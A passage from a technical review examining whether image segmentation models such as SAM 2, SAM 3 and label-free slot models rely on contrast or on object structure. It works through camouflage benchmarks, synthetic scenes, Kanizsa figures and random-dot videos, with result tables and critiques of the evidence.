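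The table gives the weighted F-measure. The comparison with SARNet, a specialised network trained on camouflage, is approximate because Zhao and colleagues ran the SAM models on all the camouflaged images in CAMO and COD10K, including those that specialised networks train on.

| Model and prompt | CAMO | COD10K | NC4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, no prompt | 0.631 | 0.694 | 0.698 |
| SAM, clicks | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
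| SAM, box | 0.853 | 0.863 | 0.878 |
| SAM 2, no prompt | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.237 |
| SAM 2, clicks | 0.771 | 0.864 | 0.854 |
| SAM 2, box | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.920 |
| SARNet | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.851 |

Without prompts, SAM 2 scores far lower than the first SAM on camouflaged objects, but with box prompts it scores higher than both SAM and SARNet. Boxes would not have raised its scores this much if they had been low because SAM 2 couldn't outline anything with a faint edge.

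Part of the drop from SAM to SAM 2 comes from SAM 2 producing fewer masks. Tang and Li (2024), in *Evaluating SAM2's Role in Camouflaged Object Detection*, counted 218,508 masks from SAM on the COD10K test images and 33,522 from SAM 2, or about 108 and 17 per image. With fewer masks, one is less likely to fit the animal. Merging also helps a model that cuts the animal into many small pieces, as it did in the texture experiments of Cohen and colleagues. SAM 2's default quality checks, which probably left much of the texture unmasked in those experiments, may also discard masks of camouflaged animals.

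Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on five sets of photographs of salient objects, meaning objects that stand out. The table compares SAM 2's weighted F-measure on these sets with its scores on the camouflaged sets, giving the range for each group. Zhao and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but it is directly relevant to whether the models follow contrast.

| SAM 2 | Camouflaged objects | Salient objects |
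|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.17–0.26 | 0.45–0.72 |
| Box | 0.89–0.92 | 0.75–0.96 |

Without a prompt, SAM 2 does much worse on camouflaged objects than on salient ones. With a box around the object, it averages 0.90 on both, although the salient average is lowered by one dataset, PASCAL-S, and the other four average 0.94. The first SAM does slightly worse on camouflage even with a box, averaging 0.86 compared with 0.90 on salient objects. Weak contrast therefore seems to affect mainly whether SAM 2 proposes the animal at all, and much less how well it outlines the animal when a box marks its position.

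A box shows part of the outline. An oval animal fills about 79% of the tightest box around it, so marking the whole box would give an unweighted F-measure of 0.88. Most animals have legs, tails or wings and fill less of their boxes. For an animal that fills half its box, the score would be only 0.67. SAM 2 is probably well above this baseline on average, but the study doesn't report the baseline. The two groups of photographs also differ in more than contrast, so the small gap is suggestive but doesn't measure what contrast contributes.

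To locate the animal without using the true mask, Tang and Li asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, for the camouflaged object's coordinates and passed these to SAM 2. SAM 2 then scored 0.640 on the COD10K test images, compared with 0.271 without a prompt and 0.902 with a true box. The gap between the LLaVA and true-box scores is probably due largely to errors in LLaVA's coordinates. Newer vision-language models locate objects better than LLaVA does.

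SAM 2's most striking result comes from the video dataset MoCA-Mask, where Tang and Li report a weighted F-measure of 0.691. Two specialised methods, TSP-SAM and SLT-Net, scored 0.444 and 0.357. But Tang and Li gave SAM 2 three random points from inside the true mask in the first frame of each video, so it only had to track the animal, while the other two methods had to find it. The score is a good result for tracking but little evidence of how well SAM 2 detects camouflaged animals.

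Zhao and colleagues found that SAM 2 scored higher on MoCA-Mask when given more help. Its S-measure was 0.790 with a box in the first frame, 0.820 with the full true mask in that frame, and 0.860 with true masks in five frames. The original SAM, which has no memory of earlier frames, scored 0.817 with a true box in every frame and 0.660 when each box came from its own previous mask. Video also contains motion, which can reveal an animal that is almost invisible in any single frame, so success on video isn't evidence about still photographs.

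### SAM 3 and the word "camouflaged"

SAM 3 can search for a target from a phrase, so it doesn't need a box, but its results can depend on how the phrase is worded. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) prompted it with "camouflaged object" on COD10K. The model returned a confident detection for only 2% of the images, and its output had an IoU of 0.010. Taken alone, this would be the worst result in the SAM family.

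The cause is the presence token. SAM 3 multiplies every candidate's score by the token's estimate and keeps only candidates that still reach 0.5. If the estimate is 0.1, a candidate with a score of 0.9 ends up at 0.09, so SAM 3 drops it however good its mask is. When Wu and colleagues set the presence estimate to 1 and changed nothing else, the IoU rose from 0.010 to 0.469. SAM 3 also produces a second map, which marks all the pixels that match the phrase. This map had an IoU of 0.473 before the model applied the presence estimate to it.

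Changing the phrase had an even larger effect:

| Phrase, on COD10K | Images with a detection | IoU of the map before the presence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "camouflaged object" | 2% | 0.473 |
| "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |
| The animal's class name | 67% | 0.797 |

All three rows use the same photographs, so the contrast is the same in each. A map with an IoU near 0.8 means that SAM 3 can locate and outline many of these animals from a name alone.

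Wu and colleagues also prompted SAM 3 with "salient object" on the five sets of objects that stand out, which serves as a control here, although they present it for another purpose. SAM 3 detected something in only 1–3% of those images, and the map before the presence estimate had an IoU between 0.25 and 0.51. On the three camouflaged sets, the same map scored between 0.47 and 0.52. SAM 3 therefore detects nothing for "salient object" about as often as for "camouflaged object", even though salient objects have plenty of contrast. Both phrases describe how an object relates to its surroundings, whereas SAM 3 was trained on phrases that name things. SAM 3.1 detects nothing for such phrases at almost the same rate.

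Camouflage may still cause SAM 3 to miss some objects. On datasets of ordinary categories, it typically detects the named thing in 99% of images that contain it, compared with 67% for the animals in COD10K. That gap could come from low contrast or from unfamiliar animal names.

Markov, Ailuro and colleagues (2026), in *GRTO*, trained a vision-language model to supply both the phrase and the boxes for SAM 3. They rewarded it based on the IoU of the final mask and discarded everything outside its boxes. With SAM 3 unchanged, the weighted F-measure was 0.840 on COD10K, 0.843 on CAMO and 0.876 on NC4K. Training SAM 3 as well raised these to 0.874, 0.860 and 0.895. Neither model had trained on NC4K. SAM 3 thus already had most of the ability to outline camouflaged animals before it was trained on images chosen for camouflage, though that training helped.

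Photographs of camouflaged objects also give some support to the contrast view. Markov and colleagues measured how well SAM 3's original features separate the target's pixels from the background's, much as textural separability does with the first layer of a classifier. Of the three kinds of task they studied, camouflage had the poorest separation and improved most when they trained SAM 3. Across eight test sets, poorer separation correlated with larger improvement, with a coefficient of 0.62.

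### From failure to reliance on contrast

The usual argument from camouflage is that a model that fails where contrast is weak must have been relying on contrast. The full argument needs five steps.

1. The model knew which object to segment and still returned a bad mask.
2. The photograph contains enough information to outline the object without strong contrast.
3. Apart from contrast, the photograph is like those on which the model succeeds.
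4. Weak contrast therefore caused the failure.
5. A model that fails for this reason follows contrast instead of the object.

Many published failures don't satisfy the first step. A model that masks everything in the picture has no particular target, and SAM 3 evidently can't interpret the prompt "camouflaged object". Results from prompting with a box or a familiar name are much better evidence, and the SAM models mostly succeed with those prompts.

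Whether the photographs contain enough information is harder to settle. People outlined every object in CAMO, so the objects can be seen, but the annotators had minutes for each image and knew that it contained something. Le and colleagues remark, without having measured it, that people easily miss a camouflaged object until they are told one is there, and can then find it by scanning the picture carefully. A fair human comparison would give people the same box or phrase as the model, a fixed time and no other help, then score their masks by IoU.

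Photographs of camouflaged objects also differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to contrast. The difficulties Le and colleagues list in CAMO include small objects, objects partly hidden by others, thin parts such as insect legs, cluttered backgrounds and distracting objects, any of which can lower a score. In Markov and colleagues' experiments, training SAM 3 on camouflage raised IoU by 2.6 percentage points overall but by 4.0 points for the smallest fifth of the targets. This suggests that size was part of SAM 3's difficulty, though small animals may also be better camouflaged. A study could test the effect of size by comparing camouflaged and conspicuous animals that cover the same number of pixels.

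Unfamiliar species raise a similar problem, because a model can't recognise a faint insect that was missing from its training data. *ViCo-SAM3* (2026) tests a model based on SAM 3 on the 3,770 test images in OVCamo, another set of camouflaged photographs. The 61 categories in these images are all absent from OVCamo's training images, so training on OVCamo can't teach the model those categories, though SAM 3's earlier training may have included them.

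Even if weak contrast did cause a failure, that would show only that the model uses contrast, not that it follows contrast instead of the object. Testing for that requires an image where following contrast and following the object would produce different masks. Some camouflaged animals have bold markings that could make this possible, such as a moth with a dark band across pale wings. If SAM 2 received a box around the whole moth and returned only the band, that would be better evidence of a shortcut than a low average score over thousands of photographs. The usual scores can't identify such cases because they don't distinguish a mask that stops at a marking from one that misses a wing for some other reason.

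### Success after training on camouflage

Failure on camouflaged objects is weak evidence that a model uses a shortcut, and success after training is also weak evidence that it uses object structure. Specialised networks now score highly, as do versions of SAM with an adapter, a small set of trainable layers added to a large model that otherwise stays the same. *Refining Context-Entangled Content Segmentation via Curriculum Selection and Anti-Curriculum Promotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports S-measures on COD10K of 0.883 for an adapted SAM, 0.899 for an adapted SAM 2 and 0.927 for an adapted SAM 3. On CHAMELEON, its best specialised network reaches 0.922, whereas *CamoNAS* (2026) lists the original SAM at 0.635.

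The score for the adapted SAM 3 may be slightly too high. It comes from SAM3-Adapter, which Markov and colleagues list among recent methods that use the test images to choose between versions of a model. This tends to inflate scores. Markov and colleagues used a stricter procedure, making this choice with images set aside from the training data, and got an S-measure of 0.906.

A network can learn to find camouflaged animals without learning what makes a region one object. Few animals match their background perfectly, and training can teach a network to detect texture differences that were previously too faint for it to use. It would then still be following low-level cues. Researchers disagree about what kind of task this is. *SAM2-Adapter* (2024) calls camouflaged object detection a "low-level" task, while Zhao and colleagues treat camouflage as a concept that depends on the context of the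 whole scene.

A network could also learn to rely on how people photograph camouflaged animals. Someone who has found a well-hidden frog will probably put it near the centre of the frame and focus on it, which leaves the background slightly blurred. Testing on NC4K doesn't rule this out, since its photographs also come from online sources and people probably took them in similar ways. Testing only on images that contain a target makes the problem worse, because a network is never penalised for marking an object in every image. COD10K's 3,000 background images, or scenes with the animal removed, could show whether a network does this.

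He and colleagues argue that networks trained on camouflage tend to learn texture shortcuts. In their view, the easy training images are often those where a distinctive background texture reveals the animal, so a network that starts with these learns to rely on texture. They tested this on FEDER, a specialised network, using COD10K. Training on the easy images first lowered its F-measure from 0.715 to 0.697. Finishing the training with images stripped of their finest detail raised it to 0.723, and their full method, which also gives less weight to ambiguous images and pixels, raised it to 0.736.

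These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. Removing fine detail alone raised the score by 0.008. The filter removed only frequencies above 95% of the highest that the image can hold along each side, so most texture survived. If reliance on texture had been holding the network back, ordinary blurring should have helped too, but the full method scored only 0.710 when He and colleagues used blur instead of their filter. Their networks also coped better with haze, poor light and noise, but a network could become more robust in this way without representing whole objects.

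### Measuring how well an object is hidden

All the sets label camouflage as either present or absent, although a green frog on a lawn and a gecko on matching bark can differ greatly in how well they are hidden. Two recent methods score the degree of camouflage, but they measure different things.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Context-measure*, change how to score a mask. Their method calculates a degree of camouflage for each pixel of the object. It takes a band 20 pixels wide around the object, cuts the object and the band into patches of 7 × 7 pixels, and repaints each object patch with the most similar patch from the band. If the repainted object looks almost the same as the original, it was well hidden. For a colour difference Δ between the original and repainted pixel, the degree of camouflage is

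D = (e^(8(1 − Δ/100)) − 1) / (e^8 − 1)

D is 1 when the colours are identical, about 0.45 when Δ is 10 and about 0.02 when Δ is 50. Each pixel of the object then has a weight of 1 + D in a modified form of recall:

R = Σ r(1 + D) / Σ (1 + D)

Here r is the credit for recovering a given pixel, which also depends on how much of its neighbourhood the mask covers. The final score combines R with F, a measure of how well the true object supports the predicted mask:

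C = 2.2 × F × R / (1.2 × F + R)

Suppose half of an insect matches the bark perfectly (D = 1) and the other half stands out (D close to 0). If we ignore the effect of neighbouring pixels, a model that marks only the conspicuous half has an R of 1/3, and one that marks only the hidden half has an R of 2/3. Ordinary recall is 1/2 in both cases. Context-measure thus penalises a model for finding only the conspicuous part of an object, the error we would expect from a model that follows contrast. But R alone doesn't show that a model made this error, because many other errors can produce the same value.

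To test Context-measure, Wang and colleagues had 15 people rank sets of three masks for the same photograph and kept 200 sets on which everyone agreed. They report 1 minus the rank correlation between a score and the human order, so 0 is perfect. Context-measure scored 0.0325, the weighted F-measure 0.055, IoU 0.079 and the S-measure 0.0825. Swapping two neighbours in a set of three adds 0.5 for that set, so 0.0325 is equivalent to one such swap in each of 13 sets, and 0.055 to one in each of 22 sets. The improvement is small, and keeping only unanimous rankings removed the difficult cases. A version of Context-measure without the camouflage weights scored 0.04, so most of the gain over the F-measure comes from how the method relates nearby pixels. Wang and colleagues also found that the measured degree of camouflage becomes unreliable when a filter or heavy compression has distorted the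 colours.

Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues (2026), in *SeamCam*, rate the photograph instead of the mask. They start from the idea that an animal is well hidden if it is hard to locate even when the viewer knows the species. Their method gives the species name to Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text, and keeps up to seven of its boxes, including ones with low confidence. SAM 2 turns each box into a mask. The method then tries every combination of these masks, up to 127 of them, and compares each combination with the true mask M:

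SeamCam score = 1 − max IoU(combined masks, M)

Suppose an animal covers 1,000 pixels and SAM 2 returns three masks: 600 pixels of its body, 200 pixels of its leg, and a 300-pixel leaf beside it. The body alone has an IoU of 0.6, and the body with the leg has 0.8. Adding the leaf lowers this to 800/1,300, or 0.62. The best combination is the body with the leg, so the SeamCam score is 0.2, which means the animal is fairly easy to find.

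Karimi Monsefi and colleagues showed pairs of photographs to 94 people, who chose the one in which the animal was harder to find. Over 2,390 judgements, the SeamCam score agreed with the majority choice 78.82% of the time. CamOT, an earlier score based on how similar the object's features are to the background's, agreed 54.07% of the time, barely better than guessing (50%). For example, CamOT gives a polar bear on snow a high camouflage score because its colour is close to the snow's, but people see the bear at once.

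If low-level similarity to the background predicts so poorly what people find hard, people must be using something else to find the animal, perhaps its shape or shadow. Photographs with high similarity that people still find easy would test segmentation models better than the current sets do, because they come closer to meeting the requirement that the image contains enough information to find the animal. However, neither study asked people to outline the animals, so these judgements rank the photographs by difficulty but don't provide a human IoU to compare with a model's.

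SeamCam also can't be used to choose the photographs for a test of SAM 2, because it uses SAM 2 to make its masks. If SAM 2 failed on a plainly visible animal for a reason unrelated to camouflage, the photograph would still receive a high camouflage score. We would therefore learn very little from a study that sorted photographs by SeamCam score and found that SAM 2 does worse on the high-scoring ones. The human choices don't have this problem, and a test could use them directly. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues also point out that existing sets often contain cropped or partly hidden animals. They collected 1,521 photographs in which the animal is clearly visible, to use as a starting point for generating new camouflage. Computer-generated scenes, such as the camouflage set of ClevrTex, avoid the uncertainty about outlines because the program that draws the scene records which pixels belong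 to each object.

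## Synthetic scenes in which colour and texture do not mark the object

Computer-generated scenes provide exact masks and let researchers control each cue separately. For example, a program can cover a cube and the floor beneath it in the same gravel while leaving the cube's shape, position and shadow unchanged. Researchers have used such scenes mostly to test models trained without labels, and for many of these models, the training specifically favours following colour.

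### Why reconstruction rewards grouping by colour

Many label-free models learn by rebuilding their training images from a few parts:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a handful of short codes, often called slots.
2. A decoder turns each code into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture applies.
3. The model combines the masked pictures into one image.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared difference between this image and the original.

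These steps don't refer to objects. The codes are short, so the model has to divide the image into parts that are easy to describe, and the designers expect those parts to be objects. A whole object can be easy to describe, but a region with a single colour is the easiest.

Suppose a model reconstructs an image using two codes, each of which can hold only one brightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The image has 1,000 pixels. A ball with equal areas of black and white stripes covers 200 of them, and the floor is white. If one code represents the ball and the other the floor, the best brightness for the ball is 50, which is wrong by 50 at each of its pixels and gives a total squared error of 200 × 50², or 500,000. If one code represents the black stripes and the other represents everything white, the error is 0. Training therefore favours the second division, although a mask of the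 black stripes has an IoU of only 0.5 with the ball. If the ball were plain black, the same training would separate it perfectly from the floor, and the model would seem to have found an object when it had only grouped pixels by brightness.

Real codes hold many numbers and can describe shading and some patterns. Making them longer doesn't reliably help, because if one code can describe the whole image, the model can reconstruct the image without dividing it into objects. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, tested two models on objects with complex textures and found that changing the size of the codes was not enough to improve segmentation. The models separated objects better when a single module reconstructed both the shape and the appearance of each object.

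### ClevrTex

Label-free models did well on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with plainly coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey background. To find out how much the models depended on the plain colours, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) rendered 50,000 similar scenes with realistic surfaces for *CLEVRTEX*. Each scene has three to ten objects, and the possible shapes include a more irregular one, a monkey's head. Each object and background gets one of 60 materials, such as brickwork, fabric or forest floor.

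ClevrTex also has variants that change one aspect of the scenes. One has textured objects on a plain background, and another has plain objects on a textured background. In the camouflaged variant, a single material covers all the objects and the background, so only lighting, shadows and perspective reveal the objects. A further test set uses 25 new materials and four new shapes, including a teapot. The models tested on the camouflaged variant and this further set had trained only on the main ClevrTex scenes. The table gives the mIoU of all ten models, counting the background as a region.

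| Model | CLEVR | ClevrTex | Plain background | Plain objects | New materials and shapes | Camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DTI-Sprites | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| IODINE | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Slot Attention | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MONet | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
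| eMORL | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| MarioNette | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| SPACE | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Genesis-v2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SPAIR* | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every model did worse on ClevrTex than on CLEVR, and nine of the ten improved when the objects were plain again. Slot Attention improved most, from 0.23 to 0.63. The size of that gain is uncertain because Slot Attention's score on CLEVR varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.25) and the variants have no published spread. The paper prints the same mIoU and the same reconstruction error for Slot Attention and SPAIR* on plain backgrounds, so one of those entries is probably a misprint.

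The models that could partly segment textured scenes by assigning pixels to codes mostly found regions of consistent colour, which sometimes coincided with objects. We would expect this from the striped ball. The reconstruction errors are also consistent with this. MONet reconstructed the ClevrTex images most accurately but reached an mIoU of only 0.20, whereas GNM had one of the largest errors and segmented best. Karazija and colleagues suggest that a model may segment better by ignoring texture than by representing it.

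New materials and shapes barely changed GNM's score (0.42 to 0.41), but it fell by more than half when everything in the scene had the same material. On the camouflaged scenes, the better models tended to separate light areas from dark ones. We don't know how well people would do on these scenes, so part of the drop may be because the images lack the information needed to pick out the objects.

Later models have done much better on the main set. The developers of eMORL soon raised its score there from 0.13 to 0.30. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) describes a slot-free network that is competitive with slot-based models on ClevrTex, and *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that its method consistently captures complete objects there. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask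 Guidance* (2025) presents another label-free model, trained only on COCO photographs. Its ClevrTex masks closely match the true ones in the published examples, though it still has trouble separating objects in very crowded scenes. Texture alone therefore no longer stops label-free models from segmenting objects, but we can't infer from good masks on the main set how a model would do when object and background share a material.

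### Making real images simpler

ClevrTex makes simple scenes harder. Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, worked in the other direction and simplified real images until label-free models could segment them. They defined seven measures of difficulty, four for the objects and three for the background. The similarity in colour between objects, for example, is

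similarity = 1 − d / (255√3)

where d is the average distance between the objects' mean colours and 255√3 is the distance from black to white. The other object measures are the amount of brightness change inside an object, how far its outline departs from a convex one, and how much the objects in an image differ in size. For the background, they measured brightness change, similarity in colour to the objects, and irregularity of outline.

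They then removed these difficulties separately and in combination, training a new model on each altered set. The table shows the results for small COCO images with the background blacked out. The score is average precision in per cent, and a mask counts as correct if its IoU with an object is above 0.5.

| Change to the objects | AIR | MONet | IODINE | Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
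| Each filled with its average colour | 2.9 | 34.5 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| Outlines made convex | 3.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Each given a distinctive texture | 7.4 | 80.0 | 40.8 | 31.8 |
| Sizes made similar | 12.9 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| All four changes | 36.4 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 83.7 |

Mask R-CNN, which was trained on human masks, scored 46.0 on the unaltered images, so they contained enough information to do far better. MONet and IODINE improved greatly when the colours were made simpler or more distinct, but hardly at all when the outlines were. AIR, which represents objects as boxes, gained more from making the objects similar in size than from any other single change. Slot Attention needed several changes at once, and its results with distinctive textures varied widely between runs.

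Yang and Yang also restored the real backgrounds and then altered them. With the original backgrounds, IODINE correctly marked the background in 10.1% of images and Slot Attention in 0.1%. A new background texture that contrasted with the objects raised these figures to 92.7% and 88.1%, but average precision for the objects rose from almost zero to only 1.2% and 2.1%. Strong contrast let the models separate the objects from the background but did little to help them tell one object from another. Even Mask R-CNN scored just 11.3% on the original versions of these images, so they were hard for any model.

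A new model was trained on each altered set, so, like those of Mütze and colleagues, these experiments show what a model can learn from, not which cue it would use on ordinary photographs. High scores on the altered sets also aren't evidence that the models use object structure, because grouping pixels by colour would work very well on flat-coloured objects against a black background.

Yang and Yang recommended building more explicit assumptions about objects into label-free models, and *unMORE* (2025) does this. It trains a network to predict whether a region contains an object, where the object's centre lies and how far each pixel is from the boundary, then uses these predictions to split or merge candidate regions. It clearly outperforms earlier label-free methods on six datasets, including COCO.

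### Figures that only grouping defines

In the Kanizsa figures, part of the object's outline has no contrast, so a model that only follows contrast cannot find that part. Lonnqvist, Wu and Herzog (2024), in *Latent Noise Segmentation*, made six sets of images based on such figures and on other Gestalt principles, the rules by which people group parts into wholes. In one set, small squares form groups because they are close together. In another, some of the scattered line segments trace a circle.

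The training images are unambiguous because each object has its own colour, chosen independently of the others. A Kanizsa training image shows four discs and a square that differs visibly from the background. In the test images, the square and the background have the same colour, and only the missing wedges of the discs reveal the square.

The researchers tested two existing label-free models, Genesis and Genesis-v2, and their own method, which starts with a network trained only to reconstruct images. The method adds small random changes to the network's internal code and groups the output pixels that change together, whatever their colours. As a control, the researchers grouped pixels by their colours in the same network's reconstruction. The table gives each method's ARI, where 0 means chance agreement.

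| Test images | Genesis | Genesis-v2 | Grouping by reconstructed colour | Grouping by shared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanizsa squares | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Closure | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Continuity | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Proximity | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Object behind another, with a colour gradient | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Striped square on stripes | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.97 |

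On most sets, Genesis's masks often followed colour values instead of the intended grouping, even where its score was high. The two right-hand columns come from the same kind of network, so their difference on the Kanizsa squares comes from how the researchers extracted the masks. Similarly, Orenstein and colleagues found that SAM 2's features contained texture information that its masks did not use.

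However, the successful method was given the correct number of groups for each image and had learned from its training images that four discs come with a square. It may therefore have completed a familiar picture without any general ability to see closed figures. Lonnqvist and colleagues derived the target masks from earlier research on perception and did not test people on these images.

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on photographs respond to illusory contours. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) disputes an earlier claim that they don't. That claim was based on the networks' classifications, but the paper argues that the effect should be visible in their internal features. *Finding Closure* compared such features for nine convolutional networks. Six represented a Kanizsa triangle as somewhat similar to a complete triangle, but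 the effect was much weaker than for triangles with gaps in their sides. The other three, including ResNet-50, showed no reliable effect, though the measure may have been too insensitive to detect one.

The evidence is more favourable for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, a task that rewards continuing a contour across a gap. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) finds that the triangle appears in a masked autoencoder's features when the discs line up and disappears when they don't. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) intervenes on parts of the decoder to find which ones contribute to completing contours and Kanizsa squares. But good performance on other tasks does not show that a model has this ability. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests closure and grouping by similarity in 15 image encoders and 30 larger models,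 and reports differences from human grouping that do not show up in ordinary accuracy scores.

### Moving dots

A Kanizsa figure still contains some visible edges, but random-dot videos can remove even these. Each frame is a field of scattered dots. The dots inside an invisible object move with it, while the others move with the background. The object can't be seen in a single frame, but people see it as soon as the video plays because they group things that move together.

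Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, tested whether models can segment moving random dots without being trained on them. They rendered 1,001 realistic videos of one object moving in front of a moving background, and used 901 for training. Each model combined a fixed motion estimator with a small segmentation network that learned to turn the motion estimates into a mask. They then replaced the remaining 100 videos with random dots that had exactly the same motion.

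They estimated motion with 40 optical-flow models, which are networks that compute features for two successive frames and match them to find where each pixel has moved. They compared these with a motion-energy model from 1998, which neuroscientists had fitted to brain recordings. If we stack the frames of a video, a dot moving to the right traces a slanted line through the stack, and the slant depends on the dot's speed. The motion-energy model applies filters that respond to particular slants, so it doesn't need features that identify the moving object. The table gives the IoU for the motion-energy model and some of the optical-flow models.

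| Motion estimator | Realistic videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++, best version | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GMA, best version | 0.895 | 0.054 |
| GMFlow, best version on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| PWC-Net, best version on dots | 0.729 | 0.347 |
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |

The models that were most accurate on realistic videos were among the least accurate on dots. Since the motion was identical in both, an estimator that depended only on motion would have produced the same estimates for each. The flow models must therefore have relied on surface appearance to measure motion.

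Twelve observers watched one-second dot videos and then chose which of two shapes had moved. Each model's answer was the shape that best matched its mask. The observers did better than every flow model, while the motion-energy model did as well as they did.

The team also retrained parts of the motion-energy model on the realistic videos. With the original filters, the IoU was 0.759 on those videos and 0.600 on dots. Retraining one layer raised the score on realistic videos to 0.776 but lowered the score on dots to 0.563, and retraining two layers gave 0.804 and 0.468. When the team trained every layer from scratch, the score on dots fell to 0.027, though this version also did worse on realistic videos (0.593). The architecture can evidently handle dots, but training on realistic videos moved it towards a shortcut that works only on them.

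The motion-energy model is a set of simple local filters, and the small network that turned its output into masks had the same design for every estimator. The model's success therefore doesn't show that it represents objects. Even when contrast doesn't reveal the object in any single frame, a model can pass the test by using another low-level cue, such as motion.

Later studies have found similar failures. *GenMatter* (2026) collected human judgements on 27 random-dot videos and compared them with the output of FlowSAM, which segments moving objects from optical flow. The two were almost unrelated (r² = 0.04). In *Time Blindness* (2025), video-language models scored 0% on content that is visible only over time, though much stronger models have appeared since.

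### Figures made of coloured dots

Some colour-blindness tests show a number made of dots in one range of colours among dots in another. Colour marks the number, but the number has no continuous edge, and the sharpest contrast is around the individual dots. A model that followed contrast would therefore mark individual dots rather than the number.

*ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) generated 70,200 images of this kind from plain black-and-white silhouettes, using crosses, stars and polygons as well as dots. It tested vision-language models on nine tasks, such as naming an animal, counting shapes or finding the largest one. Ten people averaged 88.4%, while the best model, GPT-4o, scored 20.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.1%. On the plain silhouettes, GPT-4o scored 77.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.7%, so they could recognise most of the shapes when nothing hid them. Much stronger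 models have long since replaced both.

These models answer in words rather than masks, so a wrong answer may come from the image encoder or the language model. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 10,800 pairs of images, each with a silhouette and its camouflaged version, and rewarded the image encoder for representing both in the same way. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 6.9% to 61.0%. Fine-tuning without that reward raised the score to only 31.7%, so the improvement came partly from the reward. Even the best version named only 47.7% of the hidden figures in the recognition task, while people named 89.7%.

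### The objection from unfamiliar images

Dot plates, Kanizsa squares and random-dot videos look nothing like most training images. A model could fail on them because they are unfamiliar, and still use object structure in photographs.

Yang and Yang's test of DINOSAUR, a label-free model that groups features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, supports this objection. The model divided real scenes into reasonable regions but did badly on plainly coloured shapes against a blank background, where contrast alone would have been enough to separate them. Yang and Yang attribute the failure to features that do not carry over to images so unlike ImageNet. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) also reports that segmentation models pretrained on natural images do not reliably segment unfamiliar polygons until fine-tuned. Some of those models had learned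 to assign pixels to named classes, none of which was a polygon, so they may have failed to name the shapes rather than to outline them.

But unfamiliarity doesn't always cause failure. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) finds that recent segmentation models separate objects very well on benchmarks unlike their training data. GNM also handled new materials and shapes in ClevrTex, but failed when familiar materials no longer distinguished the objects. These camouflaged scenes were also unfamiliar, since the training scenes combined different materials, but the comparison makes novelty alone a less likely explanation for the failure.

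People's success with dots answers only part of the objection. It proves that the images contain enough information, but people have had a lifetime of practice watching things move against similar backgrounds, and the model has not. A model's failure on dots shows that what it learned does not extend to dots. It does not show whether the model relies on contrast, texture or shape in photographs, which usually contain all three. Success without training on dots is more informative, because it proves that the model can segment objects without the missing cue.

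The objection would be easier to assess if each test included equally strange images with the missing cue restored. For random-dot videos, researchers could colour the object's dots red and leave everything else unchanged. If a model segmented the red dots but not the grey ones, the dot format couldn't explain its failure. The plain silhouettes in ChromouVQA are a weaker control because they remove the dots along with the camouflage. A plate with black dots for the figure and pale dots for the background would keep the dots and make the figure obvious.

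## Changing one cue while the object stays the same

Colouring an object's dots red in a random-dot video would give two versions of a scene that differ only in the colour of those dots. Researchers can make similar pairs from ordinary photographs by changing one property, such as the object's colour or the background, while keeping the object and its true mask the same. If the model's mask changes and the edit altered nothing else, the change in that property must have caused it.

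Editing one cue in an image keeps the rest the same. This gives stronger evidence than comparing an easy dataset with a hard one, where the objects may differ in more than contrast, as with camouflaged animals. We can also compare the model's results on each object before and after the edit. If a model outlines a red bus correctly but misses part of the same bus in grey, we can check whether the error lies where the edit weakened the contrast.

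### Reversing brightness

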